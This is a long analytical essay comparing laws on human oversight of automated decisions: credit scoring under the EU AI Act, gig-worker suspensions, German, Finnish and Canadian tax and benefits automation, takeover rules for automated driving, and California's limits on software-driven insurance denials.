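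Planted errors also have to be unambiguous, such as a repaid debt that the software treats as open, while many real mistakes are ambiguous. If a bank refuses a borrower who would have repaid, it never finds out, because it never makes the loan. Experiments can therefore measure how well a reviewer detects faulty data, but they show much less about the reviewer's judgment in a close case.

Article 14 requires a system that enables oversight, and an inspector can often still tell without a 200-file experiment when a system fails to do so. For example, a person can't interpret a number that comes without any explanation. The rule should therefore work tolerably well against obvious failures, but it will be much weaker when a well-trained person with a well-designed screen has stopped paying attention.

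### The invented lender under Articles 14 and 26

Once the duties apply, the invented lender's software will be high-risk because it assesses people's creditworthiness, however carefully the clerk reviews the refusals.

The clerk has the necessary authority but no known training, and 20 seconds per file is poor evidence of support. The clerk also sees only the score. If the software cannot display the main reasons for each score, the provider is probably at fault too, for breaching Article 14. If the software can display them but the lender has hidden them to save time, probably only the lender is at fault. A lender that developed its own software would bear both parties' responsibilities.

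The lender might comply without reviewing every refusal. Suppose it replaces the clerk with a trained analyst who reads a random sample of 40 of the 1,000 applications, at 15 minutes each, and can override results or stop the software. This takes 10 hours, while a proper review of all 300 refusals takes 75. If the software misreads repaid debts in 5% of files, the sample has about an 87% chance of including at least one affected file. The analyst could then have the fault corrected for everyone, while a clerk correcting one file at a time might never do so. But the sample would miss most individual errors, and the lender would still need an exception under Article 22 and a human review for applicants who ask.

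If the fault is serious enough for the lender to suspend the software, people would have to decide all 1,000 applications, which would take 250 hours at the same pace. Some lenders can meet the separate duty to monitor the system by following the governance rules in financial services law, but they must still assign competent overseers.

All this assumes that the Act applies to the software. If the software was in use before 2 December 2027 and its design does not change significantly after that, Articles 14 and 26 do not require the lender to change either the bare score or the clerk's 20-second review.

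### Suspending a courier

*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) is narrower and stricter than the AI Act. Its rules on software cover platform work whether or not the worker is legally an employee, unlike California's SB 947, which leaves out independent contractors. The directive also covers systems that "take or support" decisions, so a platform can't avoid its rules by having an employee approve the output.

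Article 10(5) of the platform-work directive requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any equally harmful decision. A platform that wants to suspend a driver at three in the morning after a passenger reports an assault therefore needs someone on duty. This staffing costs money, but a wrongly suspended driver loses their income immediately.

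The article does not specify what this person must know or consider. A platform could argue that an employee who clicks "confirm" has taken the decision. The Amsterdam judges who found Uber's human intervention barely more than symbolic would probably reject that argument, but they were applying the GDPR. The directive would be clearer if it included their standard.

Article 10(2) sets stricter requirements for the people who oversee the systems and evaluate the effects of individual decisions. Platforms must employ enough of them, and they need the competence, training and authority to override the software. They are also protected from dismissal and discipline for doing this work. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act contain no equivalent protection. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of the decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved.

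Article 11 adds a remedy. The platform must give the worker written reasons for a suspension by the day it takes effect, and provide a competent contact person to discuss it with. If the worker requests a review, the platform must send a precise and substantiated written reply within two weeks. The article does not expressly require a new reviewer.

The directive's deadline for correcting a decision can fall before its deadline for answering a worker's request for review. If a decision infringes the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of "the adoption of the decision". Suppose a platform suspends a courier on 1 March and the courier asks for a review on 10 March. The platform has until 24 March to reply, but a literal reading of the directive requires it to correct any infringement by 15 March. National legislators could resolve this conflict when they write the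 directive into their own law.

Article 11 also excludes "business users" as defined in an earlier EU regulation on online platforms. These may include genuinely self-employed drivers who sell rides to consumers. Such drivers would still benefit from the rule that a human must take the decision, but would need another legal basis for a right to review.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to bring the directive into national law. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met some of the directive's requirements. On the day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted eight countries that had not published even a draft, including Germany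 and Denmark. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) report in *Employees without Employers* that the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, had already urged the federal government to present one.

According to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026), unions warn that other countries plan to weaken existing labour law, although the directive states that it is not a valid ground for reducing workers' protection.

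The delay matters because people generally can't rely on a directive directly against a private company. A courier in Berlin whose account an algorithm closes this month must therefore use the GDPR and existing German law. In August 2026, before the directive's deadline, Dutch regulators used the older rules to fine Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. In the four countries that acted in time, data protection authorities can now enforce the directive's rules on software with fines up to the GDPR's highest limit, €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

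## Tax and benefits: when the law sends a case to an official

Under the platform-work directive, a human must decide every account suspension, however simple the facts. A tax office that handled every return this way would need far more staff. Tax and benefits laws therefore set scope conditions that let software decide ordinary cases and leave the rest to an official. In German tax law, the sorting depends on a filter and on the taxpayer. In Finland, officials sort matters in advance, while the Canadian government bases the human role on how much harm a decision could do.

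### The German rule: no reason for an official to step in

Section 155(4) of Germany's Fiscal Code lets a tax office assess tax by fully automated means, using the data it holds and what the taxpayer has declared. The office may do this only to the extent that there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case (*soweit kein Anlass dazu besteht* in the German text, which Haufe's *Abgabenordnung § 155 Steuerfestsetzung* reproduces). The GDPR permits such assessments under its exception for decisions that a law authorises.

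An English translation uses "provided" instead of "to the extent", which suggests that a single reason sends the whole return to an official. The German wording also supports a narrower reading, in which the official reviews only the doubtful item and the software processes the rest. Dividing the return this way saves work, but an official who sees only a claim for a home office may not notice that the same person claims to commute five days a week.

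Legislators did not define "reason", but they gave one example. Section 150(7) requires every return that could lead to a fully automated assessment to include a field where taxpayers can give information that *in their view* calls for an official. Using the field this way is a reason for an official to step in, whether or not software classifies the case as unusual. Taxpayers can therefore request human involvement before the decision, and the office cannot offer an appeal instead, as a California business can.

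Without such a reason, the authority's decision is complete when the machine finishes processing. Nobody has to sign it, so the law at least does not encourage token review. But the office can skip the usual hearing before an automated assessment, so the taxpayer may get little warning. Under section 121 (Omnilex, *Abgabenordnung (AO)*), it can also omit the reasons for the assessment if the circumstances of the case do not call for them.

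An empty field does not guarantee an automated assessment. Section 88(5) lets tax offices use risk management systems, which are programs that judge whether a return needs further investigation. Such a system must meet at least four requirements:

1. Random selection picks enough cases for comprehensive review by officials.
2. Officials examine whatever the system flags.
3. Officials can also choose cases for comprehensive review themselves.
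4. The authorities regularly review whether the system achieves its aims.

### One return, with and without a note

Suppose a teacher files an electronic tax return. The employer has already reported the salary, and data reported this way generally count as the teacher's own statements unless the teacher enters something different. The teacher also claims €3,200 for a cookery course and leaves the free-text field empty.

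If the risk management system flags the teacher's €3,200 deduction for a cookery course, an official examines it. If the system does not flag it, and neither random selection nor an official picks out the return, the software issues the assessment. The software may accept the deduction without anyone checking whether the teacher needs the course for work, or it may reject the deduction if a programmed rule treats such courses as private. If it rejects the deduction, the teacher has a month to object, and an objection requires the office to re-examine the whole case.

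If the teacher writes in the field that the school wants them to teach home economics from September, an official has to deal with the claim before the office decides it. The official can ask for a letter from the school and judge whether the course was for work. The filter could not have detected this, because no figure on the return shows it.

A note draws an official's attention to a claim that the filter might have let through, and the official may still refuse the deduction. This gives a taxpayer with a weak claim a reason to leave the field empty, though they must still declare everything truthfully. The note helps a taxpayer whose claim is sound but looks odd, as long as they know about the field and realise how the claim looks.

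### How many returns no official sees

In Baden-Württemberg, risk management software cleared 18% of income tax cases without an official in 2025, according to a document of the state parliament, the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg. No AI application was involved. The share had been 12.61% in 2022, 12.88% in 2023 and 15.93% in 2024, as Finanzministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Leistungsbilanz 2024* (2025) shows. The 2024 share amounts to roughly 747,000 of about 4.69 million cases.

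The Act that allowed full automation dates from July 2016. Nine years later, an official still had some part in more than four out of five cases in that state. That part may sometimes have been small, since an official can clear one flagged item without reading the return.

### What the filter misses

Under case law going back to the 1950s, tax offices need not investigate further when no doubts arise. Brandt cited this rule at a 2016 parliamentary hearing on the reform, arguing that the government had paid too little attention to how much freedom the courts already gave tax offices. But the rule suits officials better than software, because an official reading a file can have doubts that software was not designed to flag.

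The tax officials' union DSTG gives an example of a doubt that someone had anticipated. A company that changes shareholders may lose the right to deduct past losses, so an official has to check the case if a shareholder's tax number changes. But a shareholder who moves to another town may also get a new number, in which case the official checks a company whose ownership has not changed.

Filters may also miss mistakes that cost the taxpayer money. The Fiscal Code requires tax offices to consider facts in the taxpayer's favour, and under section 89 they should suggest a correction when someone has obviously left out a claim by oversight or ignorance. An official who sees receipts for a wheelchair but no claim for the disability allowance could point this out. A fully automated assessment would miss the omission unless a programmer had anticipated it.

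Random selection is the main protection against oddities that nobody foresaw, but the samples are small. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a state audit, reports that Rhineland-Palatinate cut its random selection rate from 3% of cases to 2%, the level in the other states. Suppose the filter would clear 10,000 returns, of which 300 contain an error it cannot detect. A 2% sample of 200 returns would catch about 6 of these errors, and a 3% sample about 9.

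The sample is more useful for testing the filter. Six errors in 200 returns suggest an error rate of 3%, although the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4% to 6.4%. This works only if officials check the sampled returns completely. The auditors stressed that officials must not check only the points the system flags, because they would then learn nothing about the errors it misses. Even when the sample shows that another 294 errors probably exist, Section 88(5) does not expressly require anyone to look for them.

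It also sets no standard for the regular review. At the 2016 hearing, the hacker association Chaos Computer Club proposed as a standard that the system should find more returns with real errors than random selection does, without a bias towards particular groups of people or kinds of error. This is a good test, and the random sample already provides the comparison. Outsiders can't easily apply it, because the authorities must keep details of the system secret if publishing them could endanger even and lawful taxation. The secrecy is sensible, since a taxpayer who knew that the filter ignored deductions below €500 could claim €499, but it leaves the checking to insiders and auditors. Bavaria's audit office, the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof, reports that the state parliament asked the government in May 2022 to correct the defects of its income tax risk management system.

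In a newer pilot in Kassel, Hesse, selected taxpayers receive an automatically prepared assessment without having to do anything first (Pappelbaum 2025, *Steuererklärung ohne eigenes Zutun*). This could remove the tax return and, with it, the free-text field. The tax office already has plenty of data on employees and pensioners, but it can't know about a cookery course, for example, unless they report it. These taxpayers need another way to report such details, such as a draft they can correct.

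### Section 35a: no discretion for software

For many other official decisions in Germany, such as permits, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act allows full automation only if a legal provision authorises it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of evaluative judgement. An authority has discretion if the law leaves it a choice, as when it "may" waive a fee in cases of hardship. It has a margin of evaluative judgement if the courts largely defer to how it applies a standard to the facts, as in grading an oral exam.

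Hardship waivers and exam grades are therefore reserved decisions, even if nobody notices that a case is unusual. But section 35a applies by type of decision, and an individual case can be difficult even where the authority has no choice about the outcome. If every resident is entitled to a parking permit, someone still has to decide whether a person who spends half the week in another city is a resident. German courts usually review the meaning of words like "resident" in full, so the authority has no margin of its own in interpreting them, and section 35a does not stop software from applying them.

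Section 24 of the same Act partly fills this gap. It requires an authority that uses automated decisions to consider relevant facts that a person reports, even if the automated process would not have picked them up. Unlike the tax rule, it does not require a field for reporting them.

Benefits law follows the tax model. Section 31a of Book X of the Social Code permits a fully automated decision if there is no reason for an official to handle the case, and repeats the duty to consider facts that people report. *Verwaltungsautomatisierung nach dem Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Besteuerungsverfahrens* (Birner, 2023) examines the tax, benefits and general rules together. Only the general rule expressly excludes discretionary decisions.

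Tax law lets software make some otherwise discretionary decisions by having someone exercise the discretion in advance. Software may attach conditions to an assessment if general instructions from the finance ministries require them. It may also impose a late-filing penalty by itself where the law makes the penalty compulsory, for instance when someone has not filed an annual return within 14 months of the end of the year it covers.

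All these rules concern *fully* automated decisions. If software drafts the refusal of a hardship waiver and an official approves the draft, section 35a does not apply, and it does not specify what the official must do before approving.

### Finland: has anyone considered this case?

Section 53e of Finland's Administrative Procedure Act allows automation if the authority has assessed in advance that a matter contains nothing that needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered any parts that need it. The rule took effect on 1 May 2023, and authorities had until 31 October 2024 to adapt existing systems, according to Finnish Customs.

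In the second situation, an official and a program can share a case. Suppose a student asks for extra months of a study grant because of illness. An official reads the medical certificate and accepts the illness as a reason, and the program then checks enrolment, calculates the months and issues the decision. The Finnish test is also broader than the German exclusion of discretion. Deciding whether a certificate is convincing means weighing evidence, which needs individual consideration even if the law gives the official no choice about what follows.

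Hirvonen (2023) noted before the law passed that the government's proposal covered only fully automated decisions and "rule-based" automation. Officials therefore write down in advance how the software treats each situation, instead of letting it learn from past decisions. The transport agency Traficom describes its automated decisions this way and says that no person checks each one separately. The patent and registration office, PRH, also uses software to draft decisions that an officer verifies and finalises, and it distinguishes this from automated decision-making.

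Finland's Legal Register Centre says that a matter goes to a human if it does not meet the conditions for automation. The centre also tells people when software has decided their case, and it publishes its grounds for using automation in each type of matter. This is more open than the German tax filter, because people who can read the grounds have some chance of seeing that their case doesn't meet them.

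Under Section 53f, an authority may generally automate a decision about an individual only if that person has a right to ask it to reconsider, unless the decision grants what they requested. This makes human review a condition of automation, though the link is weaker where reconsideration is automated too. Finnish Customs has begun to use software for some requests for review. Customs does not automate decisions on sanctions, whereas German tax offices may automate the compulsory late-filing penalty.

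### Canada: the human role depends on the impact

The Canadian government's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has applied to federal departments since 2019. It is an instruction from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees administration, and not a statute. Before using a system to make or support decisions, a department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels:

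| Level | Likely impact | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | Software may decide without direct human involvement |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | Software may decide without direct human involvement |
| III | High, hard to reverse and lasting | A human makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high, irreversible and permanent | A human makes the final decision |

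It is sensible to assign scarce officials to the decisions where mistakes do the most damage, and a mistake about a residence permit does more damage than one about a fishing licence. But the level depends little on whether a case needs judgement. An official must decide even a routine case at level III, while a bewildering case at level II can go through without anyone seeing it. The level is set for the whole system, so an applicant's case does not move up even if a decision rated "moderate" would be disastrous for them.

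The scoring can also remove the human from the decision. A system with 55% of the possible impact points belongs at level III. But if the department earns at least 80% of the points available for precautions such as consultation and data checks, the method reduces the score by 15%, to about 47%, which is level II. These precautions may well make the software more accurate, but they don't give anyone a chance to read an unusual file.

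At levels III and IV, the department must also have a contingency plan or backup system in case the software is unavailable. The German and Finnish scope conditions set when a case goes to an official, but they do not specify how many officials the authority must keep to handle these cases.

### A month with back pay

Suppose an agency pays housing benefit to people who earn less than €2,500 a month, and its software reads incomes from payroll records. A claimant's record for March shows €3,000, but €900 of this is back pay for work done in the autumn. Under the agency's rules, the €900 counts towards the autumn months, so the claimant's income for March is €2,100 and they qualify. The software has no data on the back pay, so it refuses the claim.

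With a free-text field like the one in German tax returns, the claimant can prevent the refusal by mentioning the back pay. But they must know that this matters, and someone who does not understand the income rules has little reason to think so. If they leave the field empty and the filter flags nothing, a 2% random sample is unlikely to select the case for a full check. Section 35a would not reserve the case for an official either, because the rule about back pay leaves no discretion.

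The Finnish approach depends on whether the officials who wrote the processing rules thought of back pay. If they did, the software can send every irregular payment to a caseworker, even if the claimant doesn't know that the irregularity matters. If they did not, the claimant receives a refusal and has to ask for a correction. Enough such requests should reveal the missing rule, but the agency is then relying on the first claimants to find the gap. The legal scholar Riikka Koulu and the sociologist Terhi Esko studied the statements submitted while the Finnish legislation was being drafted. According to India Education Diary's *Empowering Citizens*, they found that efforts to digitalise administration overlook ordinary citizens and turn them into quality controllers.

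In Canada, a level II system could refuse the claim without an official. At level III, an official would have to make the decision, but an official who saw only "€3,000" on the screen would also refuse the claim.

The agency could solve this particular problem by asking every claimant whether their pay includes money for earlier work. A direct question works better than an empty field because claimants don't have to know the rules, but it helps only with unusual cases that someone has foreseen. For the others, the agency could let software grant claims and send every refusal to an official. This would cost more than reviewing a 2% sample, but waiting for a correction is harder for someone who owes rent than for most people expecting a tax refund. The official would also need to see the payslip, or at least a breakdown of the €3,000.

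## Automated driving: when the vehicle must hand over control

The rules on automated driving give times in seconds, which tax and benefits law never does. A car at 130 km/h covers about 36 metres every second, so anyone taking over from the software must do it within seconds, and something has to keep driving until they do. An agency that wrongly refuses housing benefit, by contrast, can still correct the mistake a month later. Driving rules are also easier to draft in one respect, because sensors and maps can establish whether a road has a central barrier, but not whether a claimant's case needs individual judgement.

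A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it can drive by itself, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. The system must detect when it is about to leave this domain. It then issues a transition demand, an instruction for the driver to take over. If nobody does, the car falls back on a minimum risk manoeuvre (often called "minimal risk"), bringing itself to a stop as safely as it can.

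Handover matters most at what engineers call Level 3. At Level 2, the driver must constantly supervise the software, and at Level 4 the system needs no human backup. A Level 3 system drives alone but relies on a "fallback-ready user". Connected Automated Driving's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025) gives the standard definition of this user as a qualified person who is able to drive and is receptive to the system's requests and to evident failures.

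### What triggers a demand

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorway-type roads. It has applied since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157*. The systems may operate only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and a physical barrier separates oncoming traffic. Their speed limit was originally 60 km/h and rose to 130 km/h in January 2023, but only for systems that can change lanes during a safe stop.

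When the system must issue a demand depends on the reason:

- For a planned event, such as the motorway exit on the driver's route, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody responds.
- For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, it must come as soon as the system detects the event.
- For a failure that stops the system from meeting the regulation's requirements, it must come immediately on detection.

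The driver can also trigger a demand to take over by leaving the seat for more than a second, unbuckling the seat belt, switching on the indicator or pressing a pedal hard enough. When they apply for approval, manufacturers must declare the types of situation that lead to a demand. A benefits agency using a filter has no comparable duty to list the cases that the filter will pass to an official.

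### The ten-second rule

A demand starts with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. Any film playing on the car's own display stops, but the regulation does not cover films on the driver's phone. Within four seconds, the warning must intensify and include something the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat. The system keeps driving throughout. It may slow down, but it generally may not stop unless the traffic requires it.

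If the driver still has not responded, the safe stop may begin no earlier than ten seconds after the demand started. This is a minimum, so a manufacturer can allow longer, and the driver can still take over while the car is stopping. The rule is therefore slightly different from how people often describe it, as giving the driver ten seconds to take over.

If the system or the vehicle fails severely, for example through a sudden loss of tyre pressure, the car may instead begin the safe stop at once. The ten seconds do not delay emergency manoeuvres either. If the system can't avoid a collision by braking at less than 5 m/s², it must brake harder or swerve.

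During a safe stop, the car switches on its hazard lights and should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s². It stops in the safest place it can reach, such as the hard shoulder, or otherwise in its own lane. The system then switches off, and the driver can't use it again until they restart the engine. The manoeuvre is a last resort because a stationary car in a motorway lane is still a serious hazard.

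### Checking that someone is there

The system must also monitor the driver before a handover is needed. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement, have each shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. If the driver is unavailable, the system gives a warning, and it issues a transition demand if the driver does not respond within 15 seconds.

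Under these limits, if a driver falls asleep just after the last check, the system may take 30 seconds to detect it, warn the driver for 15 and wait another 10 before it starts to stop the car. At 130 km/h, the car travels about two kilometres in those 55 seconds. The danger is reduced because the software is still driving, but a demand to take over for some other reason could come at any point.

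A driver absorbed in a film still blinks and moves their head, so they can count as available without paying attention. The regulation therefore has a second test for a driver who responds to a demand by taking hold of the wheel. The system hands over control only if it confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. A camera can confirm where the driver is looking, but not whether they have noticed a motorcycle in the next lane. A driver who steers firmly enough can override the system without passing this test.

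### The end of the motorway

For example, a car is travelling at 108 km/h (30 metres per second) towards the point where its motorway becomes an ordinary road. The system issues the demand 500 metres before that point, and the driver does not respond.

| Time after the demand | Distance left | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 500 m | Light and sound; the film stops |
| 4 s | 380 m | Stronger warning, with vibration |
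| 10 s | 200 m | Safe stop begins; hazard lights on |
| 17.5 s | 87.5 m | The car is stationary |

Braking from this speed at 4 m/s² takes 7.5 seconds and 112.5 metres. The law therefore requires the vehicle to issue the demand at least about 413 metres before the end of the motorway, or earlier if it would brake more gently. If the driver takes over after six seconds, they have 320 metres left, or almost 11 seconds at the same speed.

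The system cannot plan this way for a crate that has fallen off a lorry. If it detects the crate 150 metres ahead, the car would reach it in five seconds, before the ten seconds are over, but can stop in time by braking at 3 m/s². If it detects the crate only 80 metres ahead, the car must brake at about 5.6 m/s², which counts as an emergency manoeuvre. In both cases the software has to deal with the danger itself. The transition demand suits problems that the system can detect well in advance or can handle safely for ten seconds.

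### How quickly people take over

Whether ten seconds is enough depends on what "taking over" means. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. The averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People were slower if they were holding a phone or looking away from the road, and faster if the situation was urgent.

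Many of these results come from urgent situations, in which drivers take over faster than they would in an ordinary handover. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton put 26 people in a simulator on a motorway at 70 mph and asked them to resume control when there was no hazard ahead, sometimes while they were reading. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, so under Regulation No. 157 the car might already have been stopping before the slowest took over.

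How quickly drivers take over is also a poor guide to how well they then drive. Gold and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!"*, gave simulator drivers either five or seven seconds to take over before they reached an obstacle. Those with five seconds decided faster but generally drove worse. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues switched off the automation either at regular intervals or after drivers had looked away from the road. Drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

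The obvious objection to the regulation is that it lets people stop paying attention and then expects them to be ready within seconds. The experiments partly support this. Ten seconds is enough for most people to take the wheel, but apparently not to drive as well as they normally would. Simulators can understate drivers' performance because nobody can get hurt, or overstate it because participants expect a handover. Someone whose car has not requested a handover in three months may be much less prepared than those participants.

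The safe stop answers only part of the objection, because it protects only drivers who don't respond. A driver who grabs the wheel after three seconds and glances at the road switches the system off, and may then steer badly for half a minute. Emergency braking stays on, and the car may reduce its steering support gradually, but the driver is in charge. Manufacturers could make the system wait to hand over control until the driver has watched the road for several seconds. But drivers sometimes grab the wheel because they have seen a danger that the software missed, and then any delay could be fatal.

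### Who answers for the driving

Britain and Germany treat the person behind the wheel quite differently. Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle passes the self-driving test only for particular locations and circumstances. *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, by 39 Essex Chambers, explains that the government's authorisation must specify them, so the operational design domain becomes part of a legal document.

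While an authorised feature is driving, the "user-in-charge" is a person who is in a position to control the vehicle but isn't doing so. Under the Act's *Part 2 Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), this person generally commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives, such as when the software runs a red light. The immunity doesn't cover the user's own condition or qualifications, so being drunk or unlicensed can still be an offence.

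The user's immunity ends if the vehicle has issued a proper transition demand and the time to respond, the "transition period", has run out. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* describes this as a prime example of liability returning to the user. A user who takes over keeps some protection for what the software did beforehand. For example, if the software entered a bend too fast and the car crosses the centre line despite the user's careful steering, the user is not to blame.

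If the transition period in the motorway example were ten seconds, a user who slept through the demand would lose the immunity just as the car began to brake. For the next 7.5 seconds, they could be liable for driving that the software was still doing. That gives users a good reason to stay awake, though it is harsh on someone who fell ill. The Act's definition of a transition demand does not specify a number of seconds. The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales concluded in a joint report that users need not monitor the driving. The report also addressed the need for a clear, multi-sensory signal and enough time to gain situational awareness.

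These liability rules were not in force when the Act became law. Gardner still expected ministers to develop the secondary legislation on authorisation and licensing (*UN automated driving regulation*, July 2026).

German law has no comparable immunity. Under the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*), a person who activates an automated driving function and uses it to control the car remains its driver. Section 1b, added in 2017, lets drivers turn their attention away from the traffic, but they must stay alert enough to take over at any time. They must take over without undue delay if the system demands it, or if they notice, or should have noticed from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer exist.

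This second duty makes the driver a backup in case the system fails to detect its own limits. If heavy snow has covered the lane markings and the system does not demand a takeover, a German driver who keeps reading may be at fault. A driver is liable for injuries unless they prove they were not at fault, and the vehicle's keeper is usually liable regardless of fault. The duty is sensible for dangers anyone would notice, but it is hard to say what is "obvious" to a driver whom the law allows to look away.

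### Technical supervision in Germany

A driverless shuttle has nobody on board to receive a demand to take over control. Since 2021 the German Act has allowed such vehicles in approved operating areas if a natural person, called the technical supervision, can intervene from elsewhere. The vehicle proposes a manoeuvre and supplies data about the situation, and this person decides whether to approve the manoeuvre but does not usually steer.

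For example, a delivery van might block a shuttle's lane, and the shuttle can pass only by crossing a solid line. The shuttle stops and proposes driving around the van. The supervisor checks the camera images and approves the manoeuvre if it is safe. The shuttle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and must not carry it out if it would endanger people. The supervisor must also switch off the driving function when the vehicle signals that this is necessary, and contact the passengers immediately after a safe stop.

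This handover is much less urgent than one at Level 3, because the shuttle makes itself safe first and a slow answer mainly causes delay. Staffing matters more. If one person covers 20 shuttles that each need three minutes of help every four hours, the work takes a quarter of their time. If a burst water pipe stops all 20 at once, the last shuttle waits 57 minutes before the person reviews its proposal.

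### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. Of the two parallel texts, UN Regulation No. 185 lets countries that apply it accept each other's approvals, while a global technical regulation covers a separate but overlapping group of countries that includes the United States and China. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that a UN official expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027. Countries in the second group must also start their own procedures to adopt the rules, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains for the United States.

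The new rules cover systems with and without a fallback user. If there is one, the system must verify that this person is ready before it transfers control, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. If nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state.

However, they are less exact than Regulation No. 157. *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, a drafting record from GlobalAutoRegs, describes them as relying more on a "safety case" and monitoring in use than on pass/fail tests. A safety case is the manufacturer's structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. This approach can accommodate a robotaxi in a city centre, where a ten-second rule written for motorways would make little sense. It also depends more on the manufacturer's judgement and the regulator's ability to challenge it.

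Consumer Reports (2026) objected that the draft's benchmark of a "competent and careful human driver" was insufficient without objective criteria. The organisation also wanted any American reporting rules to cover miles driven and whether a system had asked the driver to intervene or started a safe stop. Regulators could use such reports to measure how often real drivers fail to take over, which simulators cannot establish. If 10,000 demands led to 40 safe stops because nobody responded, the failure rate would be 0.4%. Regulators would still need data on the following 40 seconds to learn how well the drivers in the other 9,960 cases drove.

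## Health care: denials and therapy reserved for licensed clinicians

Driving rules specify the timing of a takeover to the second, but require little of the person taking over beyond a licence and some attention. Health-care laws focus more on who the person is, and reserve some decisions for licensed people. In California, only a licensed clinician may refuse care as medically unnecessary, and in Illinois, only a licensed professional may provide therapy. A licence is evidence that someone knows enough to decide a case, but not that they read the patient's file.

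### Who may refuse care in California

In utilization review, American health insurers check whether care that a doctor has requested or already given is medically necessary. Insurers denied about a quarter of all claims in California in 2024, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance claims* (2025), though that figure presumably includes denials for other reasons, such as missing paperwork.

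California's Senate Bill 1120 (AGORA, *California SB 1120*, 2024), in force since January 2025, governs software used to review whether care is medically necessary. California already allowed only a physician or other licensed professional who is "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" to deny or modify a request as medically unnecessary. SB 1120 added that software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care based even partly on medical necessity. The clinician must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

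The restriction applies only to refusals. The insurer's other staff may approve a request, and nothing in the bill stops software from doing so. This is sensible, since a wrong refusal can harm a patient's health, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money. *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers* (Tobey, Birrane and Kopans, 2024) points out that software may also assist with a refusal. But it may not base its determination solely on group data. If the average patient needs ten physiotherapy sessions after a knee replacement, a tool can't recommend stopping at ten without considering the individual patient's condition.

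It is unclear what counts as a "delay." If software immediately approves 80 requests and sends 20 others to a doctor who takes three days, it has arguably delayed those 20. But the word can reasonably be read to exclude time spent waiting for the required human review, as long as the insurer meets its deadlines of five business days for an ordinary request and 72 hours for an urgent one.

An insurer that refuses a request must explain its clinical reasons and give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. Few other laws on automated decisions require an organisation to name the reviewer to anyone outside it. A reviewer who may have to defend a refusal to another doctor has a reason to read the file first, though SB 1120 sets no minimum time for doing so.

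Other states passed similar laws in 2025, but they differ on how much influence software may have:

- Texas bars automated systems from making an adverse determination "wholly or partly".
- Maryland largely follows California.
- Nebraska, since January 2026, forbids only a denial whose *sole* basis is an algorithm.
- Arizona, since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually and to use independent judgement.

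Nebraska's wording has the same weakness as the French rule of 1978, because an insurer can comply by adding a second reason to the algorithm's output. None of these laws covers everyone in the state, because federal law generally keeps states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves and largely displaces state rules for Medicare Advantage.

### 1.2 seconds per case

Cigna's PxDx process shows what these laws have to prevent. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong described it in March 2023 in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. PxDx checks whether a patient's diagnosis is on the list of those for which Cigna considers the test or procedure necessary. If it isn't, the claim goes to a company doctor, who can sign denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending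 an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna replied that PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI, and that it helps pay doctors faster. It also said that the review happens after treatment, so nobody is denied care. The last point is true, but the patient may have to pay the bill if the claim is denied.

The doctor's signature adds nothing if matching codes requires no medical judgement, which is perhaps Cigna's best argument for not having doctors read the files. An insurer that thinks software can decide these claims should ask legislators to allow it, with a proper appeal for patients, instead of having a physician approve 50 refusals at a time.

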